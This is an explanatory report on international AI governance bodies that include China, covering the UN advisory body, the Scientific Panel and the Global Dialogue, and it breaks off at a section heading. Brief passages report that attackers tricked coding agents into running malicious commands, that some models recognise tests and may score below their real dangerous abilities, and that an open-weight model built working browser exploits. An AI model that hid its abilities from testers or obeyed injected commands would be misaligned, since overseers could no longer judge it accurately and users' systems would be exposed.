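# International AI governance bodies that include China: what the UN and the AI summits produced, and what enforcement requires

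## Six things an international body can do, and why China's membership matters

An international body for artificial intelligence (AI) lets governments study the technology together, agree on rules for it or hold one another to those rules. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* reports that in May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, backed a US-led body with China as a member. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

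International bodies differ widely in their powers. Many publish reports and host meetings, while a few can send inspectors and start a process that ends in sanctions.

### The six functions

Six functions cover most of what an international body might do. The hygiene of a city's restaurants gives an everyday example of each.

| Function | What the body does | In a city's restaurants |
|---|---|---|
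| Assess evidence | Gathers and weighs what experts know | Doctors trace what made diners ill |
| Discuss | Brings the parties together to compare views | Owners and health officials meet about the outbreak |
| Set rules | Writes principles, standards or duties | The council sets a maximum temperature for fridges |
| Check compliance | Collects evidence on whether parties keep their promises | An inspector puts a thermometer in the fridge |
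| Judge violations | Formally decides whether a party broke a rule | A hearing officer rules that the fridge was too warm |
| Impose costs | Penalises the violator, or triggers a penalty elsewhere | The city fines the owner or closes the kitchen |

A body that performs only the first three functions is a framework-writing forum. It may write excellent rules, but it cannot find out whether anyone follows them. An enforcement body performs all six functions. It need not impose penalties itself, because it can pass its findings to an institution with the power to act, such as the UN Security Council. Diplomats call this step referral. Some bodies fall between the two, such as an inspectorate that can check compliance but cannot judge or punish violations.

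*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the functions differently, into eight. Four concern research and access to the technology. The other four, grouped under rulemaking and enforcement, are setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. The list has no separate entry for formal judgment or penalties. The paper later discusses consequences that states could impose themselves, such as refusing to import AI from places that the organisation has not certified, much as countries close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

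Checking also varies in how intrusive it is. Ho and colleagues place self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, at the mild end. ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, go further by examining whether a country has adopted the right regulations and, in some cases, whether it applies them. The most intrusive option for AI would be to detect and inspect large data centres, roughly as the IAEA does with nuclear facilities. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is to get states to agree to it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of technical controls on AI chips, separates monitoring, which detects what the chips are doing, from verification, which proves that a party's claims of compliance are true. Arms-control negotiators usually use "verification" for both, meaning the whole process of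 collecting and checking evidence that a party is doing what it promised.

### How states take on duties

A treaty becomes law for a state in stages. Negotiators adopt a text, and each willing government signs it. By signing, a state signals that it intends to join and agrees not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Its main duties begin only after ratification, the state's formal consent to the treaty, which in many countries requires a vote in the legislature. Most treaties also need a minimum number of ratifications before they take effect for anyone. Decades can pass between signature and ratification. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it. The treaty has never entered into force because it requires ratification by both countries, among others.

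A text is binding if it creates a duty under international law, as a ratified treaty does. Summit declarations are non-binding, so a government that ignores one breaks a political promise but no law. Governments often prefer non-binding texts because they can agree on them quickly and without asking a legislature.

Whether a rule is binding is separate from whether anyone enforces it. A treaty can create a binding duty without providing an inspector, a judge or a penalty. The FATF's standards are not treaty law, yet Ho and colleagues note that many states outside its full membership adopt them because they see them as in their own interest.

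Voting rules determine how hard it is to reach agreement. Under consensus, a text passes if no state formally objects, so one government can block it, and the wording tends to drift towards what the most reluctant state will accept. Majority voting is faster, but states rarely let a majority impose new duties on them unless they have agreed to this in advance. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions on AI are only recommendations. The Security Council can bind every UN member, because members agreed to this in the UN Charter, but a substantive decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China. An AI body that relied on the Council to impose penalties would therefore depend on the consent of the two countries it would most need to restrain.

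An international body has only the powers that states give it. It has no police force and cannot levy taxes. Its budget and its inspectors' right to enter a building come from a founding agreement. That agreement does not bind states that stay outside it, and members can usually leave after giving notice.

### Models for an AI body

Most proposals take one of four shapes, and Ho and colleagues matched each to existing institutions. A scientific commission would assess risks and opportunities, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. A standards organisation, like ICAO or the IAEA, would write safety rules, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. An access body would bring advanced AI to countries that cannot build it, much as Gavi does with vaccines. A joint research project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would pool scientists and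 computing power for work on safety. Only the standards organisation would have checking compliance among its main tasks. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, sorted the literature into seven models instead, including separate ones for enforcing restrictions and for emergency response. Proposals often use the IAEA as a template, but Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, found that many scholars think it a mistake to copy any single institution. Some of them expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with no hierarchy among them.

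### China's weight in AI

The United States and China are far ahead of all other countries in AI, but China is a distant second in compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Estimates of China's share range from about 5% to 15% because they count different things. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel on AI looked at the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and attributed roughly 75% of their computing power to the United States and 15% to China. The research group Epoch AI instead used customs records and figures on domestic production. It estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China.

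China's share of AI computing power is lowest when chips are counted by owner. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled in past US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled through 2025 were equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all the compute in China. Domestic production is unlikely to close the gap soon, because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

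The two countries together have between 82% and 90% of the total in the two counts based on location. A body that included both would cover most of the hardware that matters, and no other pair of members would cover nearly as much.

The gap in model quality is much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long models with downloadable weights took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

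Government testers have found somewhat longer lags. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reported in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. These estimates cover different models and tests, so they do not show a trend, but all are under a year.

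The way Chinese developers release their models also matters, because many publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can then download the model, modify it and run it without the developer's permission, and no regulator can recall the weights once others have copied them. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November 2026, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The full file takes up about 5.6 terabytes, and even a heavily compressed version needs about 1.4, far more than a home computer can handle, so individuals mostly use the model through companies and cloud providers with large servers.

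Developers use these models heavily. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that directs developers' requests to hundreds of models, Chinese laboratories accounted for 73% of tokens (the units of text that models process) in the latest week tracked as of 3 December 2026, against 19% for American ones, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. These figures measure volume on one developer platform, whose customers probably care a good deal about price, and not share of all AI use. American models had 81% of the app download market in the third quarter. Closed models took 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

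For safety rules, though, a capable model can matter just by being available. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could create working attacks from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that it did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. On cyber tests, the model performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

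### The membership dilemma

A body without China would leave a leading developer outside its rules. Suppose the United States and its allies banned the release of any model above a certain level of hacking ability. Going by the lag estimates, a Chinese company could publish the weights of a comparable model roughly three to eight months after American laboratories reached that level. The delay might be longer if Chinese developers learn partly from the American models that the ban would keep off the market. Either way, the ban would delay the release of such models, but probably not by much.

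Gaining time can still be worthwhile. Ho and colleagues suggest that smaller groups of frontier states, or of aligned states with the right expertise, may need to deal with urgent risks first. Smaller groups decide more easily, but countries left out at the start may be harder to enlist later. A body without the United States would leave out more than one without China, since roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute would lie outside it.

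A body that includes China, by contrast, needs terms that both Washington and Beijing accept. The best-known precedent, the Baruch Plan of 1946, is discouraging. The United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take control of all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union refused. Historians give several reasons, including the emerging Cold War and worries about sovereignty. According to one study in Hatz's review, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance, and the lesson is that a rival will not see terms as fair if they lock in the other side's lead. By the same account, the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Washington and Beijing have no comparable shared view of what stability in AI would mean.

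They already disagree about who leads and who gets the chips. Lehane spoke of a US-led body. The World Internet Conference (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, called for a system centred on the United Nations and described export controls and technological blockades as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation. The report makes this case at length and its writing group came from Chinese institutions, but it is not a statement of Chinese government policy, and one of the two people who led it works at Cambridge.

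Even governments that agreed on leadership would have reasons to hesitate. Ho and colleagues point out that a state may fear that others will cheat in secret, or that inspectors will pass its secrets to an adversary. They propose inducements, such as access to AI technology or computing power for states that take part. For China the obvious inducement would be the advanced chips that US export controls withhold, but Washington would give up part of the hardware lead that the controls exist to protect if it offered them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, thought a narrower agreement was possible. He told Fox Business in May that the United States and China might agree on new cyber standards, since neither wants "rogue actors" to use AI for harm, but he expected the results to be "a little bit limited".

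## The UN advisory body of 2023–2024 and the fate of its recommendations

The United States and China both belong to the United Nations, whose Secretary-General, António Guterres, told reporters on 12 June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the UN transcript, he valued the IAEA's deep technical knowledge and its regulatory functions, though he called those functions limited. He added that only member states could create such an agency, not the Secretariat, the UN's own staff.

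Five weeks later Guterres took the idea to the Security Council at its first debate on AI. According to the UN's text of his speech, he named three possible models: the IAEA, ICAO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. These bodies have very different powers, since the IAEA sends inspectors while the climate panel only assesses evidence. He also gave three reasons why AI would be hard to govern. Powerful models were already available to the public, software can cross borders almost without trace, and private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. As a first step, he said he would ask a group of experts for options.

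### Members, mandate and money

Guterres launched the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, for one year. He chose the members from government nominations and a public call for candidates. According to a UN web page, the body had 39 members from 33 countries, selected from more than 2,000 nominations. The body's slides give a figure of over 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. Both figures could be right if some people were nominated more than once. The UN human rights office helped run the selection, which produced 20 women and 19 men, according to the UN funding request *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

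Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, were the two members from China. The co-chairs were James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Carme Artigas, who was Spain's state secretary for AI when the body was launched. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft were also members. Everyone served in a personal capacity, so nothing Zeng and Zhang agreed to committed the Chinese government.

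Under its terms of reference, included in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had to deliver a first report with options for international governance by the end of 2023. A second report, due by 31 August 2024, could include detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency. But members also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives", which left less room for a strong agency.

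A small secretariat in the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy supported the work, and donors paid for it outside the UN's regular budget. The UN requested $357,581, which may not have been the whole cost. About $255,000 of that was for travel, mostly to bring members to New York for a two-day meeting in December 2023, and $60,000 was for staff and other personnel. The funding request rated as "very likely" the risk that developments in AI or its governance would outpace efforts at a global approach.

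### The interim report's seven functions

The advisory body published its interim report on 21 December 2023, eight weeks after the launch. Its members did not choose an institution. They set out seven functions that one or more institutions might perform, as the UN press release (2023) explains, and arranged them roughly from the softest to the hardest:

1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and what that implies.
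2. Make the governance efforts of different countries and regions compatible, and ground them in international norms.
3. Develop and harmonise standards and frameworks for safety and risk management.
4. Help countries to develop and use AI for economic and social benefit.
5. Promote cooperation on talent, computing power, data and open-source models.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate responses to emergencies.
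7. Secure compliance and accountability, based on norms.

A forum that writes frameworks could handle the first three functions. The fourth and fifth are about sharing the benefits of AI. The sixth, monitoring risks, means watching the technology rather than checking whether governments keep their promises. Only the seventh involves enforcement, where the members wrote that they could not rule out a need for legally binding norms and enforcement at the global level.

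### The seven recommendations

Before publishing its final report, the advisory body held 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts and received over 250 written submissions. The envoy's office also visited China for four days in April 2024. The report came out on 19 September 2024, according to the UN press release (2024).

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI based much of its argument on who had been left out of earlier efforts. It examined seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the Bletchley Park summit. Seven countries, including the United States, had joined all seven. China was not among them, and 118 other countries had joined none.

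The advisory body's first recommendation was to create an independent scientific panel. The panel would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new dangers emerged. The second recommendation was a policy dialogue, informed by the panel's findings, that would meet twice a year at the UN. Governments, companies and civil society would compare their approaches there, and states could voluntarily report AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

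The third recommendation was a standards exchange. The advisory body had counted 117 AI standards from four major standards organisations by June 2024, up from 3 in 2018, but there were no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness" and "safety". The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and look for gaps.

Two recommendations concerned countries that cannot build advanced AI. A capacity development network would link training centres and give officials, researchers and entrepreneurs access to training, computing power and data. A global fund would support this access with money and donated resources from governments and companies. The advisory body did not promise everyone the most advanced hardware, which even rich countries struggled to obtain.

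The sixth proposal, a global AI data framework, would set out definitions and principles for the data used to train models. It would also offer model contracts for sharing data across borders. The members said the framework's results need not be binding law. Finally, a small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the new bodies and advise the Secretary-General.

None of the seven recommendations would create a way to check whether a government or company had kept a commitment. The fund would monitor the impact of its own spending, and the incident reports in the policy dialogue would be voluntary.

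### Why the members did not recommend an agency

The members gave two reasons for not recommending an agency. They had found in their consultations that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement. Governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. The members therefore concentrated on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

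The members also doubted that the nuclear model would fit. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials and well-defined processes, and states control much of the equipment, whereas AI is a loose term for a technology spread across companies and countries. The IAEA's bargain dealt with weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither. They also considered aviation an imperfect guide, because regulators can easily separate civilian aircraft from military ones but cannot do the same with general-purpose AI.

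The refusal applied only to the present. The advisory body wrote that an institution with enforcement powers might become necessary if the risks grew "more serious, and more concentrated". It named three possible thresholds for starting a formal process:

- the prospect that someone would develop AI systems that nobody could control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state;
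- signs of "superintelligence", which the members said did not exist in the systems of 2024.

A future agency could then write safety norms, monitor systems that might threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify compliance with international obligations and report serious breaches. It could also coordinate emergency responses and help countries use AI peacefully. The list includes no power to impose penalties, although the same passage mentions enforcement powers. An agency with only the listed functions would resemble an inspectorate that reports its findings to others.

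The thresholds are vague. The members attached no measurements to them and assigned nobody to declare that AI had crossed one. The word "prospect" is especially hard to apply. Hundreds of scientists and executives had already warned in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and the members cited that statement in a footnote without treating the first threshold as met. They suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question, and warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear. Member states would decide whether to act.

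### What governments did with the recommendations

An advisory body cannot create institutions, so its proposals needed a decision by governments. That decision came on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report, when heads of state adopted the UN's *Global Digital Compact* by consensus. The Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital technology outside the military domain, annexed to a wider declaration called the Pact for the Future.

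The OECD's page *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* credits the body's recommendations with inspiring the Compact. The final report is unlikely to have changed the text in the three days between its publication and the Compact's adoption, but its ideas had reached the negotiators earlier. The Compact refers directly to the advisory body's proposal for a fund.

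Governments acted on the seven proposals to different degrees. In the Compact, they committed to creating the panel and the dialogue and arranged negotiations on the terms of both. For the fund, they only asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options. They also asked him to propose an office that would build on the existing office of the technology envoy. In place of the data framework, they requested a working group on data governance in general, to report to the General Assembly no later than its 81st session (September 2026 to September 2027). They merely called on standards organisations to collaborate, and they encouraged partnerships on capacity. The Compact's AI section contains nothing about an agency.

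The General Assembly took another eleven months to set the terms for the panel and the dialogue. It did so in resolution 79/325 (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the UN General Assembly record. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met on 6 July 2026, and the Scientific Panel presented a preliminary report the same day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). This was nearly 22 months after the recommendations.

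| Recommendation | Status in December 2026 | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Created | A panel of 40 experts, at work since February 2026 |
| Policy dialogue | Created in weaker form | A yearly meeting instead of two a year |
| Standards exchange | Created in weaker form | An online database run by existing standards bodies |
| Capacity development network | Created, with its scope unclear | A network launched in Geneva in July 2026 |
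| Global fund | Pending | A target of $3 billion, with the decision left to the Assembly's 81st session |
| AI data framework | Pending, within a broader process | A working group on data governance in general |
| AI office | Created in weaker form | An office for all digital technology |

Some of these labels are judgments. The standards database that the UN's International Telecommunication Union and its partners opened in 2025 provides the register the members wanted, but not the debate about quality. The evidence on the capacity network is thin. *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage* (2026), an article in USBE and Information Technology, reports an announcement by Fudan University in Shanghai that a UN-promoted network had begun. It describes the network's aims but not the computing power or data on offer. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies has replaced the envoy's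 office, and its web page for *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* lists AI governance alongside work on digital public infrastructure and the Compact as a whole.

The fund has moved most slowly. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (Anews, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026). In July the General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, said that the UN would not set up the fund before the new session opened in September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, 2026). The fund is also about to lose its main advocate, because Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office, at what Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues call a critical moment for global AI governance (*A Defining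 Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026).

The agreement behind the 2024 and 2025 decisions has since weakened. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution on AI governance to which the United States and the European Union had objected. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The committee split over this role even though inspections and penalties were not at issue.

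### Was the body too close to industry, or too cautious?

The body's membership is open to the objection that executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped decide whether the world needed an agency that might one day inspect their employers. The body concluded that the world did not need one yet. Its members served in a personal capacity, which is a weak safeguard against such a conflict of interest. Guterres had defended such arrangements before he picked any members. In June 2023 he told reporters that governments and international organisations struggled to match the companies' technical knowledge, and that leaving the rules to either side alone would be a disaster, according to the UN. The body also included human rights activists and academics, and the lack of support among governments would have hindered an agency whoever the members were.

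The UN stood to gain from the final recommendations, nearly all of which placed new work in or near the organisation. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* observed that the interim report also sought to claim a role for the UN. The members' strongest argument for giving the UN this role was that 118 countries had joined none of the other initiatives but already belonged to the UN. *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), by Global Partners Digital, a civil-society group that had supported the members' work, described the process as a potentially useful opportunity for the UN to lead coordination in a fractured field.

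GPD had been more critical of the interim report. Together with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), it complained that the members had cited nuclear, financial and other institutions as examples without assessing how well they would work for AI or protect human rights (GPD and ECNL, 2024). The criticism was fair, and the final report addressed it only in part. It explains where the nuclear and aviation comparisons fail and draws lessons from several other institutions, but those passages contain little about the institutions' human rights records.

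The larger criticism is that the advisory body was too cautious. Later events mostly support its members' judgment of governments, since states that have spent two years without setting up a voluntary $3 billion fund were unlikely to pay for an inspectorate in 2024. But the one-year horizon almost automatically ruled out an agency, which takes longer to create. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it to the General Assembly. The advisory body could have recommended that governments begin talks on an agency without expecting them to finish within a year, and its own warning about waiting too long was a good reason to do so.

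## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote in 2024, before governments took up the advisory body's proposals that September. The United States led the first, resolution 78/265 of 21 March, which encouraged governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and to help developing countries benefit from it. The resolution also called for an end to the use of AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. More than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored it. China led the second, resolution 78/311 of 1 July, which asked richer countries to help poorer ones build their own AI skills and infrastructure. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it.

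Both resolutions are non-binding recommendations to governments, which probably made it easier for the United States and China to back each other's texts. China's resolution, for example, called for a non-discriminatory business environment, and the United States supported it while keeping its export controls on advanced chips.

### What resolution 79/325 set up

The UN General Assembly has more power inside the UN, where it can create bodies. In August 2025, its resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), established the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue within the UN.

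The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs on single themes when they see a need. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel's two co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year.

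To select the panel's members, the Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria, in which governments may also nominate people. He then recommends 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish them.

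Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted a channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominations. Richer countries opposed any such channel. Under the final text, governments approve the list of members but have no role in approving the reports. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line.

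The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days, held alongside an existing UN event and alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, scientists and civil society take part. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a non-negotiating format, in which participants exchange practices and discuss evidence but do not draft treaties.

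Both bodies must also stay out of military matters, which the panel's members took to include autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. The resolution gives neither body the power to demand information from a company or government, or to examine a model. The panel can therefore only assess evidence and the Dialogue can only discuss it, which are the two mildest of the six functions.

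The Assembly gave the panel and the Dialogue no new money from the UN's regular budget. The Secretary-General must support them from existing resources, and donors may add voluntary contributions, which must be disclosed publicly. The panel's first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation.

### The vote on the members

When the Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025, the European Union welcomed the consensus as a "strong signal" that the UN was still relevant. The speaker for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said that the bloc had been flexible in the negotiations but had not given up its demand for robust capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves. Both statements are in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

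The consensus lasted less than six months. When the Secretary-General's list came before the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Another 72 member states did not vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Neither body can regulate anything, so the statement makes more sense as an objection to the UN having any role in AI governance.

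Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that China voted in favour. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The United Kingdom asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

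Despite Washington's opposition, the panel has two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. China also has two, the maximum for any country: Haitao Song and Jian Wang.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel held its first meeting in March 2026 and elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate. It released a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Ressa told reporters that the writing took about a month and a half. The climate panel takes six to seven years to produce an assessment, which leaves time for extensive outside review but would be far too slow for AI.

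The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers seven domains.

| Domain | One of the findings |
|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | In a trial in Türkiye, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in maths practice but fell behind in a later test without it |
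| The economy | Young US workers in exposed occupations saw a relative fall in employment of about 15%, while Danish data showed almost no effect |
| Security, systems and the environment | Attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Additional training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuaded as well as true ones |
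| Culture, autonomy and child safety | At least 24% of US adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship |
| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure whether they work |

The members found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. They also found that few organisations build these systems. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. Private companies accounted for 91% of the total. The data ran only to May 2026, which Ressa said at the launch already felt like a while ago.

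The panel's findings on testing matter most for any future inspectorate. Developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. Leading companies restrict models that exceed risk thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them. The panel compared this unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, which undergo independent assessment.

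Some models can recognise a test, which would be a further difficulty for outside testers. Such a model might score lower on dangerous abilities than it could, whether or not its developer instructed it to. An inspector who ran only a standard set of questions could therefore underestimate those abilities. Methods for looking inside a model may help, but some need access that companies would have to grant. The members listed verifying AI systems among the open problems.

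They said governments face an "evidence dilemma" because they have little evidence to act on now, but if they wait for solid evidence, it may be too late to intervene. The idea also appears in the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that Bengio chairs.

### Why the panel made no recommendations

At the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. The question was topical because the US government had just let Anthropic restore two models it had forced the company to withdraw. According to a United Nations transcript, Bengio answered that recommendations were not the panel's role and would politicise its work and damage its ability to present evidence. Ressa added that this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. The co-chairs defended the policy as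 their own, though the resolution had left them little choice.

A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that 30 years ago the climate panel had also concentrated on describing the science. That had not worked, she said, and many of the panel's experts had since begun to tell governments what to do. Bengio answered that scientific truth becomes distorted when people mix it with preferences about what to do. Scientists could argue for policies elsewhere, as he and Ressa both did. Within the UN, he said, the Global Dialogue was responsible for finding agreement on policy.

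This division of labour is sensible in theory, but it depends on the Dialogue doing its part. Ressa said "the prescribing" would happen in Geneva the following week, but the Dialogue held there had no mandate to negotiate a text.

The panel also sometimes went beyond description. In its report, it called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists, and stated that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. Both may be good ideas, but they are close to advice, and a government that already suspects the UN of overreach will notice the suggestion of a UN platform.

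### Doubts about the panel's independence

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique on the website Tech Policy Press, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that the panel had not shown how it protected itself from governments or industry. The panel had named its donors but not the amounts they gave or any conditions attached, and it had published no declarations of members' interests. The critics stressed that they had no evidence of improper influence. They wanted the panel to publish each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts, and to set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest.

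Their second complaint was that the report smoothed over disagreement. The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and dispute, but the report offers a "broad consensus" and says only that no member need endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues asked for a published method for settling disputes, much as the United Kingdom had in February, and for the report to include minority views. Ressa's account supports their complaint. She had told reporters that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that the report was the minimum they all accepted. Readers can safely treat its warnings as a minimum, but they cannot tell which members would have gone further or why.

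The critics also thought it inconsistent for the panel to warn about companies testing themselves and then rely on evidence from developers or people close to them. One of their examples is weak, because the estimate of how quickly AI is becoming able to complete longer software tasks draws on work by METR, an independent evaluator. Their criticism of how the panel chose its priorities was stronger. They thought the report put too much emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and suggested that this matched the research interests of prominent members. The report does cite Bengio's other assessment for several central claims, but it also discusses languages, children, jobs and human rights at length.

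The report partly addresses government influence. Members have promised as "UN experts on mission" not to take instructions from any government, and the panel states that it had full discretion over the content. The staff who helped with drafting answer to the panel on substance, but the rest of its secretariat is part of the UN's digital office, which has its own policy aims. These measures don't address funding or members' ties to companies. Tucker and colleagues proposed a pooled fund so that no single donor's money could be linked to a particular product. They also proposed a firewall between the scientific work and the UN office.

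The critics have connections too, which they and the website disclosed. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press has received money from the Omidyar Network. The panel could easily publish a full list of interests and donations, which would answer much of the criticism.

### The Geneva session of 6–7 July

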